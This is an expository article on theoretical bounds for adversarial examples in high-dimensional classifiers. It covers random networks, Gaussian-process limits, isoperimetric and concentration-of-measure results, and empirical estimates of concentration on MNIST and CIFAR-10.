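# Theoretical bounds on how common adversarial examples are in high-dimensional classifiers

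## Adversarial distance, random networks and Gaussian processes

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gives it a different label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term for images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every network and image they tried, they searched for the smallest change that would alter a correct label, and they always found one that was hard to see. On MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, chosen changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square) reduced a small network's accuracy to zero, while random Gaussian noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed the effect to linearity, because many tiny input changes, each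 matched to the sign of a weight, add up to a large change in the output. Their fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the training loss. With ε = 0.25, it gave one MNIST network an error rate of 89.4%.

Experiments like these find adversarial examples in the particular networks tested. Theorems cover whole classes of classifiers, and bound the distance to the nearest adversarial example and the probability that one lies within a given distance.

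### Distance to the nearest change of label

A binary classifier is a function f that takes d real numbers and returns one, with sign f(x) as the label. For an image, d counts one coordinate per pixel and colour channel. The points where f = 0 form the decision boundary. Three norms measure the size of a perturbation v:

- ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates
- ‖v‖₂, the ordinary Euclidean length
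- ‖v‖∞, the largest absolute value of any coordinate

The norms of a vector v in d dimensions satisfy ‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ ‖v‖₁ ≤ √d ‖v‖₂ ≤ d ‖v‖∞, and the gaps can be huge when d is large. The gradient sign attack with ε = 0.25 has ℓ∞ size 0.25, but its ℓ2 size over 784 pixels can reach 0.25 × √784 = 7. The 0.06 per pixel that Szegedy and colleagues reported corresponds to an ℓ2 size of about 1.6.

The adversarial distance of x is the distance, in a stated norm, from x to the nearest point with a different predicted label. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it the "local robust radius". Szegedy and colleagues minimised almost the same quantity, but they also required the altered image's pixel values to stay between 0 and 1. Dropping that requirement can shorten the distance but not lengthen it.

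The relative distance, which is the adversarial distance divided by the norm of x, is usually more informative than the adversarial distance itself. If the d entries of x all have size around 1, then ‖x‖₁, ‖x‖₂ and ‖x‖∞ are about d, √d and 1, so an ℓ2 distance of 1 is a large change for d = 4 and a tiny one for d = 100,000.

An existence result shows that an adversarial example lies within distance r, so it bounds the adversarial distance from above. A robustness guarantee shows that none lies within r, so it bounds the distance from below. The two convert differently between norms. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, start from a guarantee in ℓ1 and use ‖v‖₁ ≤ d^(1−1/p) ‖v‖ₚ to get one for every ℓp norm. For inputs with entries of size around 1, this conversion loses nothing relative to the norm of x, because the factor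 d^(1−1/p) cancels against the change in that norm. Existence results convert in the opposite direction, from ℓ∞ to the other norms.

### Changed labels and wrong labels

The results above count any changed label as a success, even if the new label is correct. Many authors want an adversarial example to be a mistake, which requires a ground truth g, the function that gives the correct label of every input. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the literature by what each paper compares with the predicted label at the altered point x′: the classifier's prediction at the original point x ("prediction change"), the true label at x′ ("error region") or the true label at x ("corrupted instance").

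These definitions agree when the classifier is right at x and the true label stays constant nearby. Photographs generally meet the second condition, since changing a few pixel values by 1% does not turn a cat into a dog. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) includes both conditions in its definition. When they don't hold, the definitions can differ widely, and each can count examples as adversarial that the other does not.

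If inputs are bit strings and the true label is the parity of a chosen set of bits, flipping any bit in the set changes the true label. Even a perfect classifier therefore has a label-change distance of 1 at every input, with distance counted in flipped bits. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) use this case in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* to argue for comparing the prediction at x′ with the true label at x′.

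The reverse failure appears in the conjunctions that Diochnos and colleagues studied, where the label is "true" only if every bit in a certain list equals 1. Suppose that the classifier's list has 100 bits and the correct list has 5. On a uniformly random string, about 50 of the classifier's bits are 0, so an adversary needs on average 50 flips to change its prediction. But the adversary needs at most six flips to reach a string that the classifier gets wrong, by setting the five bits in the correct list to 1 and, if necessary, one of the classifier's other bits to 0. Counting the flips needed to change the prediction therefore makes this classifier look much more robust than it is. FIND-S, a standard learning algorithm, often produces lists that are too long in this way.

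Diochnos and colleagues conclude that error-region misclassification should be the default definition. That seems right for a problem with a known target, but a network with random weights has no target, so only the label-change definition applies. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, therefore count an attack as successful if it flips the sign of f with a perturbation much shorter than x.

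If the true label is constant within distance r of x but the predicted label is not, then the classifier is wrong either at x or at a nearby point where the prediction changes. Under this assumption, a proof that the predicted label changes within distance r is also a proof that the classifier makes an error there. A guarantee that the predicted label does not change doesn't show that the classifier is correct, because it may give the same wrong label throughout the ball.

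### Random networks and their kernels

A random network is a neural network whose weights come from independent random draws, as they do at the start of training. With one hidden layer of width m it has the form

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x),

where the activation σ is a fixed nonlinear function, often the ReLU, σ(t) = max(0, t). Montanari and Wu draw each coordinate of each wᵢ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, draw each aᵢ with variance 1/m, and take an input with ‖x‖₂ = √d. This scaling keeps every quantity at a sensible size. Each wᵢ·x is then a standard normal variable whatever d is, and the output is a sum of m terms of size about 1/√m with random signs, so it has size about 1. Had the aᵢ had variance 1, the output would have grown like √m. Deeper networks follow the same rule: in each layer the weight variance is a constant divided by the number of units that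 feed into it.

For the ReLU, the length of x doesn't affect the label, because scaling x by a positive number scales f by the same number. For other activations, the length can matter a great deal. Montanari and Wu give the example of σ(t) = max(0, t − 1) with an input much shorter than √d. The input to every hidden unit then falls in the flat part of σ, so the output is zero and small perturbations don't change it.

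The theory also relies on the Gaussian process, a random function f whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. If f has mean zero, its kernel K(x, y), the covariance between f(x) and f(y), determines the joint distribution of these values. For example, K(x, y) = x·y/d is the kernel of a random linear function.

*Priors for Infinite Networks* (Neal, 1996) showed that, by the central limit theorem, a random network with one hidden layer tends to a Gaussian process as its width m grows.

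1. Fix any k inputs x₁, …, xₖ. Hidden unit i contributes to the k outputs the vector aᵢ(σ(wᵢ·x₁), …, σ(wᵢ·xₖ)).
2. Different units have independent weights with the same distribution, so the vector of outputs is a sum of m independent, identically distributed random vectors. Each has mean zero because aᵢ does.
3. Since aᵢ has variance 1/m, each unit adds (1/m)·E[σ(w·x)σ(w·y)] to the covariance between the outputs at x and y. Summing over the units removes the m.
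4. Provided that σ(w·x) has finite variance, the multivariate central limit theorem applies, and the k outputs become jointly Gaussian with kernel K(x, y) = E[σ(w·x)σ(w·y)].

The outputs at two inputs remain correlated in the limit because the same weights produced both. For the ReLU and two inputs of norm √d at an angle θ, the expectation is K = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/(2π). This is 1/2 when the inputs coincide, about 0.16 at a right angle and 0 when they are opposite. The kernel depends on the activation. Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, found that a sigmoid-shaped activation with long inputs gives roughly 1 − 2θ/π, which falls to −1 for opposite inputs.

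For adversarial examples, the kernel's behaviour at small angles matters because the variance of f(x) − f(y) equals K(x, x) + K(y, y) − 2K(x, y). Expanding the ReLU formula for a small angle θ between x and y shows that this variance is about θ² times the variance of f(x). A random linear function has the same leading term. Relative to its typical output, a wide one-hidden-layer ReLU network therefore varies near any given input at the same rate as a random linear function, which is one reason to take the linear case seriously as a baseline.

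Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the argument to deep networks by induction. Write ω for the constant in the weight variance and β for the variance of the biases, the random constants added at each unit. The first layer has kernel β + ω x·y/d. If one layer's values are already a Gaussian process with kernel K, the next layer has kernel β + ω·E[σ(u)σ(v)], where u and v are jointly Gaussian with the variances and covariance that K assigns to x and y. The induction sends the widths to infinity one layer at a time, because in a real network, where every width is finite, the inputs to the second hidden layer are only approximately Gaussian. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, proved convergence to a Gaussian process when all the widths grow at once.

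Williams expected the discrepancy between a network with m hidden units and the limiting Gaussian process to shrink like 1/√m. In a small experiment with one-dimensional inputs, he found that matching the Gaussian process's predictions took hundreds of hidden units, though sometimes ten seemed to be enough. The central limit theorem only gives convergence of f at finitely many inputs, but the adversarial distance depends on f at every point around x, so it calls for convergence of whole functions.

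### What the probability refers to

"An adversarial example lies within r with probability 99%" has at least three meanings, depending on which object is random.

Some results fix the classifier and draw the input at random. They concern the share of inputs that have an adversarial example nearby, and their proofs usually rest on isoperimetric inequalities, which give a lower bound on how fast a set's probability grows when all the points close to it are added. Results on random networks instead fix the input x and draw the weights at random. Montanari and Wu show that, in this setting, the probability that x has an adversarial example nearby tends to one as d grows.

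The remaining option applies after training data have come in. Given N training inputs with a vector t of target values, and noise of variance s² on the targets, one can condition a Gaussian process on the data and obtain its posterior. This is again a Gaussian process, with

mean at x: k(x)ᵀ(K_N + s²I)⁻¹ t

variance at x: K(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K_N + s²I)⁻¹ k(x).

In these formulas, k(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and the training inputs, and K_N is the N × N matrix of kernel values among the training inputs. The targets affect only the posterior mean. The posterior variance depends on where the training inputs lie and never exceeds the prior variance. With the data and x fixed, a probability over posterior draws measures what share of the functions compatible with the data have an adversarial example near x.

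A probability bound for each fixed input implies a bound on the share of inputs that have adversarial examples nearby. Suppose that for each fixed x, a random network has an adversarial example within r with probability at least 1 − δ over the weights. If x is then drawn at random, independently of the weights, the expected share of inputs without such an example is at most δ. By Markov's inequality, the actual share is at most √δ with probability at least 1 − √δ over the weights. For δ = 1%, at least nine networks in ten have adversarial examples near at least nine-tenths of inputs. The argument does not show that any network has them near every input, and it does not apply to trained networks, whose weights no longer have the assumed distribution.

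### The random linear classifier

The simplest random classifier is f(x) = b·x, where the d coordinates of b are independent normal variables with variance 1/d and ‖x‖₂ = √d. A step v changes f by b·v, which is at most ‖b‖₂‖v‖₂ in absolute value, with equality when v is parallel to b. The adversarial distance, which is the length of the shortest step to the boundary, is therefore exactly |b·x|/‖b‖₂.

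The numerator is the absolute value of a standard normal variable z. For d = 3,072, the denominator is typically within one or two per cent of 1, so the ℓ2 adversarial distance is approximately |z|. Its median is about 0.67, it lies below 1.96 in 95% of draws, and the chance that it falls below a small r is about 0.8r. None of these numbers depends on d, while the norm of x grows like √d, so the adversarial distance shrinks relative to the norm of x as d increases.

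| Input | d | Relative scale 1/√d | Median relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 3.6% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32, colour) | 3,072 | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 224 × 224 colour image | 150,528 | 0.26% | 0.17% |

The same distribution gives both kinds of bound. With probability 99% over the weights, an adversarial example lies within 2.58 of x, and with probability 99%, none lies within 0.0125. The second radius is so small because f(x) has a positive probability density at zero, so a small fraction of weight draws put the boundary very close to x. Reducing the failure probability from 1% to 0.1% shrinks the radius guaranteed to contain no adversarial example tenfold, but increases the radius guaranteed to contain one only from 2.58 to 3.29.

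The distance is short because the adversary can choose the direction after seeing the weights. If the adversary had to fix a direction at right angles to x before seeing them, and could then move either way along it, the median distance to the boundary would be √d, the same as the distance from x to the origin. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is 55 instead of 0.67. This fits the contrast that Szegedy and colleagues saw between chosen perturbations and noise, though their networks were trained and nonlinear.

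Similar results hold in other norms. In ℓ∞, the best attack is the one Goodfellow and colleagues described, which moves every coordinate by ε and changes f by εd times the average size of a weight. That average is about 0.8/√d, so the ℓ∞ distance is about 1.25|z|/√d. In ℓ1, the best attack changes only the coordinate with the largest weight, which gives a distance of roughly |z|√d/√(2 ln d). For inputs with entries of size around 1, the relative distance is of order 1/√d in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and smaller only by a logarithmic factor in ℓ1. De Palma and colleagues proved a lower bound at this scale, again up to logarithmic factors, for deep random networks in the infinite-width limit.

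The distance is this short because a random b is nearly orthogonal to any given input in high dimension. A linear classifier with b parallel to x would have a distance of √d, the full length of x. Training can turn b towards the data. Among the linear digit classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues, increasing the penalty on large weights from 0.0001 to 1 raised the average distortion needed for an attack from 0.062 to 0.14 per pixel, but also raised test error from 7.4% to 20%.

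## Isoperimetric bounds that hold for every classifier

The most general existence results fix the classifier and draw the input at random. They use only one fact about the classifier, either its error rate or how much of the input space each label covers, so they apply to a lookup table as well as a deep network. The rest of the proof concerns the distribution of the inputs. If that distribution has concentration of measure, even a small set of misclassified inputs lies close to nearly every input.

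Under the error-region definition, a point x′ near an input x is adversarial if the classifier is wrong at x′. The error set E is the set of all misclassified points, p is its probability, and its r-neighbourhood Eᵣ is the set of all points within r of E. An input x has an adversarial example within r exactly when x lies in Eᵣ. The probability of Eᵣ is therefore the share of inputs for which an adversary can cause an error with a perturbation of length at most r, and an isoperimetric inequality bounds this probability from below.

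### Gaussian inputs

Suppose that the coordinates of x are d independent standard normal variables. Write γ(A) for the probability that x lies in a set A, and Φ for the standard normal distribution function. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, due to Sudakov and Tsirelson (1974) and to Borell (1975), is

γ(Aᵣ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(γ(A)) + r) for every measurable set A and every r ≥ 0.

Equality holds for a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The half-space where the first coordinate is at most t has probability Φ(t), and its r-neighbourhood, where the first coordinate is at most t + r, has probability Φ(t + r). So the inequality means that no set of a given probability grows more slowly than a half-space. One proof starts from the sphere, where the slowest-growing sets are caps, the pieces sliced off by a flat cut. As M grows, the first d coordinates of a uniformly random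 point on a sphere of radius √M in M dimensions approach independent standard normal variables, and the caps turn into half-spaces.

Setting A = E shows that at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r) of inputs has an adversarial example within distance r. For an error probability of 1%, Φ⁻¹(p) is −2.33, so at least half of all inputs have an adversarial example within 2.33, and at least 99% have one within 4.65. The bound does not depend on the dimension d. Dimension matters only because the typical norm of x is √d, so a fixed r is a smaller fraction of that norm as d grows. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and √d is 55.4.

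| Error probability p | r that reaches half of inputs | r that reaches 99% | The same relative to √d, d = 3,072 | The same relative to √d, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.65 | 4.2% and 8.4% | 0.6% and 1.2% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 6.05 | 6.7% and 10.9% | 1.0% and 1.6% |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 7.08 | 8.6% and 12.8% | 1.2% and 1.8% |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000 lengthens the perturbation that reaches 99% of inputs by only about half. The inequality also gives the accuracy needed for robustness. The error rate p can be at most Φ(−0.1√d) if half of the inputs are to be safe from perturbations of 10% of the typical norm. That is about 1.5 in 100 million for d = 3,072 and about 10⁻³²⁹ for a 224 × 224 colour image, which is too low for any test set to confirm.

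The same inequality also bounds the distance to a label change, whether or not the labels are correct. Suppose a binary classifier gives each label to half of the Gaussian inputs. The points labelled "+" that lie farther than r from the region labelled "−" have probability at most 1 − Φ(r), and the same holds with the labels swapped, so at most a fraction 2(1 − Φ(r)) of inputs have an adversarial distance above r. A linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin attains this bound exactly, because its adversarial distances are distributed as |z| for a standard normal z. So no balanced binary classifier on Gaussian inputs is more robust in ℓ2 than this linear one, whose median adversarial distance is 0.67.

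The inequality depends heavily on the independence of the coordinates and the choice of norm. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) extends it to Gaussian inputs with any positive definite covariance matrix Σ and to every ℓq norm with q ≥ 2, including ℓ∞. The extended inequality replaces r with r / ‖Σ^(1/2)‖, where ‖Σ^(1/2)‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix Σ^(1/2) can stretch a vector in that norm. In ℓ2, this factor is the standard deviation of the inputs along the direction in which they vary most, and a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to that direction attains the bound.

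Image pixels are strongly correlated, and the inequality still holds for such inputs, but it can fail to guarantee small perturbations. For example, if each of 3,072 pixels has variance 1 and each pair of pixels has correlation 0.25, the standard deviation along the direction in which all pixels brighten together is √(1 + 3,071 × 0.25) ≈ 27.7. If a classifier errs only on the darkest 1% of these images, the r-neighbourhood of its error set reaches half of the inputs only at r ≈ 64, which is more than the typical norm of an input.

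In ℓ∞ the bound is weak even for independent pixels. The factor for the identity matrix is 1, so the guarantee is again r = 2.33 for half of the inputs, but r is now the change allowed at every pixel, in units of that pixel's standard deviation, and 2.33 is a large change. The bound cannot improve because it must hold for every classifier, and the slowest-growing sets in ℓ∞ are half-spaces that depend on one coordinate. Against a classifier that uses only one pixel, changing the others doesn't help. A half-space in a random direction is far easier to attack. For d = 3,072 and p = 1%, a change of about 0.05 standard deviations per pixel reaches half of the inputs.

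### Spheres, generators and cubes

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues began this line of work in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), with inputs distributed uniformly on two concentric spheres and labelled by which sphere they lie on. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), describe the 2018 bound as relating any model's error probability to the average Euclidean distance from the error set, with spherical caps as the extreme case. The bound uses the error-region definition of an adversarial example. On a sphere of radius √d, the distances are nearly the same as for Gaussian inputs, because any single coordinate of a random point is close to standard normal. For an error set of probability 1%, the average distance is at most about 2.33.

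This problem has a perfect classifier, which compares ‖x‖₂ with a threshold between the two radii. It makes no errors, so it has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition. The theorem therefore rules out robustness only for classifiers whose error rate is above some level, and in high dimension that level can be far below what any test would reveal.

To model data more like photographs, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that the data come from a smooth generative model, in which a function G turns a standard Gaussian vector z into an image x = G(z). They counted a perturbation as adversarial if it changed the predicted label. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, point out that the proofs also work for error regions. For the core of the argument, suppose that G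 is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that the distance between two images is at most L times the distance between their latent vectors.

1. The latent vectors whose images the classifier gets wrong form a set of probability p.
2. By the Gaussian inequality, the latent vectors within r/L of that set have probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/L).
3. A latent step of length r/L moves the image by at most r, so at least this share of images has an adversarial example within r.

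The adversarial example is itself an output of G, so it is a possible image, not a corrupted one. The bound depends on L, not on the number of pixels or latent coordinates. With p = 1%, a perturbation of size 2.33L is enough to produce an adversarial example for half of the images. This perturbation is small if L is small compared with the norm of a typical image. A generator that turns nearby latent vectors into very different images has a large L, which makes the bound weak.

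Uniform inputs on the unit cube [0, 1]ᵈ can be generated the same way, by applying Φ to each coordinate of z. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40, so L = 0.40 and the Gaussian distances are multiplied by 0.40. For p = 1% they become 0.93 and 1.86. A typical point of the cube has norm √(d/3), or 32 for d = 3,072, so these distances are 2.9% and 5.8% of the typical norm.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, removed the need for any errors. They drew x from one class, c, and counted x′ as adversarial if the classifier's label at x′ is not c, which makes it a corrupted-instance definition. Their hypotheses are that the classifier gives label c to at most half of the space, and that the density of class c is bounded. On the unit sphere, let V be the largest value of that density relative to the uniform density. Then, with probability at least

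1 − V·√(π/8)·exp(−(d − 1)r²/2)

over the draw of x, either the classifier gets x wrong or x has an adversarial example within r, where r is the distance along the surface. The proof has three steps.

1. The region with labels other than c covers at least half of the sphere. By Lévy's isoperimetric inequality, its r-neighbourhood is at least as large as that of a half-sphere.
2. The r-neighbourhood of a half-sphere misses at most a fraction √(π/8)·exp(−(d − 1)r²/2) of the surface.
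3. An input of class c is safe only if it lies in the missed part. Class c puts at most V times the uniform probability there.

For d = 3,072 and a uniform class (V = 1), the bound reaches 99% at r = 0.052. Straight-line distances are shorter than distances along the sphere's surface, so the bound also holds for the same r in ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

For the cube, let U be the largest value of the density of class c. In ℓ2 the probability is at least 1 − U·exp(−πr²)/(2πr). Shafahi and colleagues print exp(−2πr²) instead, but the inequality they derive it from supports only exp(−πr²). *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) quotes the result with exp(−πr²). The ℓ∞ bound on the cube has the same formula as the ℓ2 bound, and it is nearly useless because no pixel can change by more than 1. Shafahi and colleagues constructed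 sets that nearly match it, so a better proof would not help much. For sparse attacks, which may change k pixels by any amount, they obtained a bound of 1 − 2U·exp(−k²/d). With a uniform class and d = 3,072, this bound reaches 99% when the attack can change 128 coordinates, or 4.2% of them.

### Concentration without a known worst set

The proofs so far use the exact shape of the slowest-growing set, or a comparison with it. Mahloujifar and colleagues showed in their 2018 paper that a weaker property, concentration of measure, is enough. For any distribution and distance, let α(b) be the largest probability that can lie farther than b from a set of probability at least 1/2. Concentration of measure means that α(b) falls quickly as b grows. Their theorem uses the error-region definition and applies α twice.

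1. Choose b₁ so that α(b₁) is below the error probability p, and suppose that the b₁-neighbourhood of E had probability at most 1/2. The rest of the space, S, would have probability at least 1/2, so all but α(b₁) of the probability would lie within b₁ of S. Since p is larger than α(b₁), some point of E would lie within b₁ of S. That contradicts the choice of S as the set of points farther than b₁ from E. The b₁-neighbourhood of E therefore has probability above 1/2.
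2. Add every point within a further b₂. The enlarged set has probability at least 1 − α(b₂), so at least that share of inputs has an adversarial example within b₁ + b₂.

For standard Gaussian inputs, α(b) = 1 − Φ(b), and p = 1% gives b₁ = b₂ = 2.33, for a total of 4.65, as before. The cruder estimate α(b) ≤ ½·exp(−b²/2) gives a total of 5.59, so using the exact inequality changes the result only modestly.

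Many spaces belong to what mathematicians call a normal Lévy family, in which α(b) is at most k₁·exp(−k₂b²d) for constants k₁ and k₂, once distances are scaled so that a typical one is about 1. An adversary can then reach a share 1 − δ of inputs with a perturbation of √(ln(k₁/p)/(k₂d)) + √(ln(k₁/δ)/(k₂d)). (The printed theorem puts both logarithms under one root, which gives a smaller value, but the proof yields the sum of two roots.) Relative distances shrink like 1/√d, as they did for the random linear classifier. Examples include the sphere, the cube, Gaussian space, the group of rotations and the set of permutations. Every distribution with independent coordinates also qualifies if distance is the number of coordinates that differ. There, an error set of probability p is within b changes of at least a share 1 − exp(−b²/d)/p of inputs. With p = 1%, reaching 99% of inputs takes at most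 85 changes out of 784 coordinates, or 1,178 out of 150,528.

The relative distance still tends to zero even if the error probability shrinks as d grows, as long as the probability shrinks more slowly than exponentially in d.

### Whether images meet the hypotheses

The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues holds for any division of the space into labelled regions, including the correct one. If photographs of each kind were spread out with a modest density, the correct label would therefore also change within a few per cent of nearly every photograph. People don't see this happen, so the density bounds V and U must be enormous for photographs. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) similarly argue in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that, because human vision is a fairly robust classifier of natural images, impossibility theorems must be too general to describe such images.

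It doesn't take much concentration to make these bounds empty. A class spread evenly over a fraction q of the sphere has V = 1/q. For d = 3,072 and perturbations of 10%, the bound becomes empty once q falls below about 1.3 in ten million. The bound on the cube is even more sensitive. For 224 × 224 colour images and the perturbation size of 10 that Shafahi and colleagues used in their illustrations, a class spread evenly over a smaller cube with sides of 0.997 is already too dense for the theorem, because it fills only 0.997¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸, or about 10⁻¹⁹⁶, of the full cube. The theorem can't rule out a robust classifier for such a class, though one need not exist.

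Shafahi and colleagues recognised that the bound depends on the density of the data as well as its dimension. They imagined replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a b × b block of identical pixels, which multiplies the dimension d by b². They proved that every classifier of the original digits has adversarial examples within distance r for a given share of a class if and only if every classifier of the enlarged digits has them within br for the same share. The norm of the image also grows by a factor of b, so the limit on relative distance doesn't change. The density bound U rises just fast enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions. Real high-resolution photographs contain detail that small ones lack, so they needn't behave like enlarged digits. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who scaled photographs down to a series of smaller sizes, report that the volume occupied by each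 class shrinks exponentially as resolution rises. That undermines the bounded-density assumption, even though attacks on their trained networks became easier at higher resolution.

A more direct test estimates the concentration of real data from samples. In 2019, Mahloujifar and colleagues framed this as a search, among all sets that contain at least a given share of the images, for the one whose neighbourhood contains the fewest. Some classifier could be wrong on exactly that set and right everywhere else. If the set's neighbourhood contains few images, concentration does not force classifiers with that error rate to be vulnerable.

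The search covers only simple sets, because a sufficiently irregular set could wrap around the sampled images and avoid their neighbours, making the result meaningless. The sets were complements of unions of T boxes for ℓ∞ and unions of T balls for ℓ2. The 2019 paper proves that the best value among such sets converges to the true one as T and the number of samples grow together at suitable rates. For ℓ∞, the search algorithm ranked the images by distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, clustered the most densely packed ones, enclosed each cluster in a box and took everything outside the boxes as the error set. The result was then measured on images held out from the search.

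Prescott and colleagues replaced the boxes with half-spaces. The distance from a point to a half-space has a simple formula in every norm, and the neighbourhood of a half-space is another half-space, so the search takes little computation. Their algorithm tries directions built from the principal components of the data, the directions of greatest variance. They tested both methods on 784-dimensional Gaussian samples, where the exact answer is known. With half of the probability in the set and r = 1 in ℓ∞, the smallest possible neighbourhood has probability 84.13%. The half-space search found 84.18%, while every set found by the box search had a neighbourhood containing all the samples. With 5% in the set, the results were 26.4% for half-spaces and 89.8% for boxes, against a true minimum of 25.95%.

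In the table below, the number before each arrow is the error rate without an attack, and the number after it is the error rate when an adversary can perturb each image. The trained networks come from Madry and colleagues (2018), who trained them on adversarial examples to make them more robust. The figures are as reported in the 2019 paper.

| Data and ℓ∞ perturbation | Best set, boxes (Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2019) | Best set, half-spaces (Prescott and colleagues) | Trained network |
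|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.23% → 3.64% | 1.22% → 1.35% | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% | 1.20% → 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% | 12.70% → 52.96% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% | – |

The CIFAR-10 network starts from a higher error rate, so Mahloujifar and colleagues repeated their search with sets of about that size. The best one grew from 14.22% to 29.21%, well short of the network's 52.96%. On MNIST their matched search gave 8.28%, close to the network's 10.70%, and they suggested that the network was near the limit. But the half-space results show that the limit is at most about 1.75%, so the small gap seems to be the result of a poor search. In ℓ2 the gap was already wide. For MNIST perturbations of length 1.5, the best union of balls grew from 1.08% to 2.12%, while the error of a robust classifier by Schott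 and colleagues rose from 1% to 20%.

The inference would hold even if both methods missed sets that grow more slowly, because missing them can only overstate concentration. The true limits would then be even lower, and concentration would explain even less of the trained networks' vulnerability. However, the classifier in question is hypothetical. Building it would require the correct label of every image, and Prescott and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm could learn it from data.

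The estimates also concern the best possible error set, not the one that training produces. A trained network's errors could well lie in small pockets scattered through the space, whose neighbourhoods together cover far more than the neighbourhood of a half-space with the same probability. High-dimensional geometry could still matter a great deal for such a network, but the explanation would also have to include why training leaves errors of that shape, which a theorem about every classifier cannot show.

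### Small volume and separated classes

Pal and colleagues instead asked what the existence of a robust classifier implies about the data. Their inputs lie in the unit ball, at least 0.1 away from its surface. They use the corrupted-instance definition, so the robust risk at r is the probability that the classifier gives some point within r of an input x a label other than the true label of x. If this risk is at most δ, then for at least one class k, there is a set that contains at least 1 − δ of the class and has volume at most C·exp(−dr), where C is the volume of the region that the classifier labels k. If the K classes are equally common, a bound of this form holds for every class, with Kδ in place of δ and the volume of the largest labelled region as C.

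The proof relies on the Brunn–Minkowski inequality. For two sets A and B in d dimensions, let A + B be the set of all sums a + b with a in A and b in B. Then Vol(A + B)^(1/d) ≥ Vol(A)^(1/d) + Vol(B)^(1/d).

1. The robust risk is an average over the classes, so some class k has a robust risk of at most δ. Call the region with label k R.
2. Let R₋ be the part of R whose points lie at least r inside it. An input of class k is safe from perturbations of length r only if it lies in R₋, apart from points near the surface of the ball, where there are no data. So R₋ contains at least 1 − δ of class k.
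3. Adding a ball of radius r to R₋ gives a set that still fits inside R. By Brunn–Minkowski, Vol(R)^(1/d) ≥ Vol(R₋)^(1/d) + r·Vol(unit ball)^(1/d).
4. R lies within the unit ball, so the last term is at least r·Vol(R)^(1/d). Rearranging gives Vol(R₋) ≤ (1 − r)ᵈ·Vol(R) ≤ exp(−dr)·Vol(R).

For d = 3,072 and r = 0.01, the safe part takes up less than 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the region. In high dimension, almost any set meets this condition on the data, even though it sounds severe. A ball of radius 0.9 has 0.9ᵈ of the volume of the unit ball, which is less than exp(−0.1d), and Pal and colleagues already assume that all the data lie in that smaller ball. For d = 3,072 and any r up to 0.1, every such distribution satisfies the condition, provided that the region labelled k fills more than about a ten-millionth of the unit ball. The theorem is correct, but its condition excludes hardly any distributions.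 Similarly, the exponential shrinkage that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report prevents the bounded-density theorems from ruling out a robust classifier, but it does not show that one exists.

Small volume is not sufficient either, since two classes could occupy the same small set. The partial converse therefore also assumes that the classes are separated. Suppose that each class k has a set Sₖ that contains at least 1 − δ of it, and that at most γ of class k lies within 2r of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has robust risk at most δ + γ. This classifier gives label k to every point within r of Sₖ that is not also within r of another class's set, and labels the remaining points arbitrarily. If x lies in Sₖ and more than 2r from the other sets, every point within r of x is within r of Sₖ and more than r from the others, so it has label k. This argument relies on the separation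 between the sets and does not use their volume.

One of their examples shows why the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not cover such data. Class 1 occupies a small cap around a point P on the unit sphere, with a density that makes the distance from P uniform between 0 and 0.1. Class 2 is uniform over the rest of the sphere. In high dimension nearly all of a cap's area lies near its rim, so a uniform distance from P requires a density that is infinite at P, and V is unbounded. The linear classifier that separates the cap from the rest of the sphere is quite robust. A perturbation of length r can move only the points within r of the rim out of the cap, and these make up a fraction r/0.1 of class 1. At r = 0.05 that is half of the class, in every dimension. If class 1 were instead uniform over the whole sphere, with d = 3,072, then for any classifier that gives label 1 to at most half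 of the sphere, at least 98.6% of the class would be either misclassified or vulnerable to perturbations of that length.

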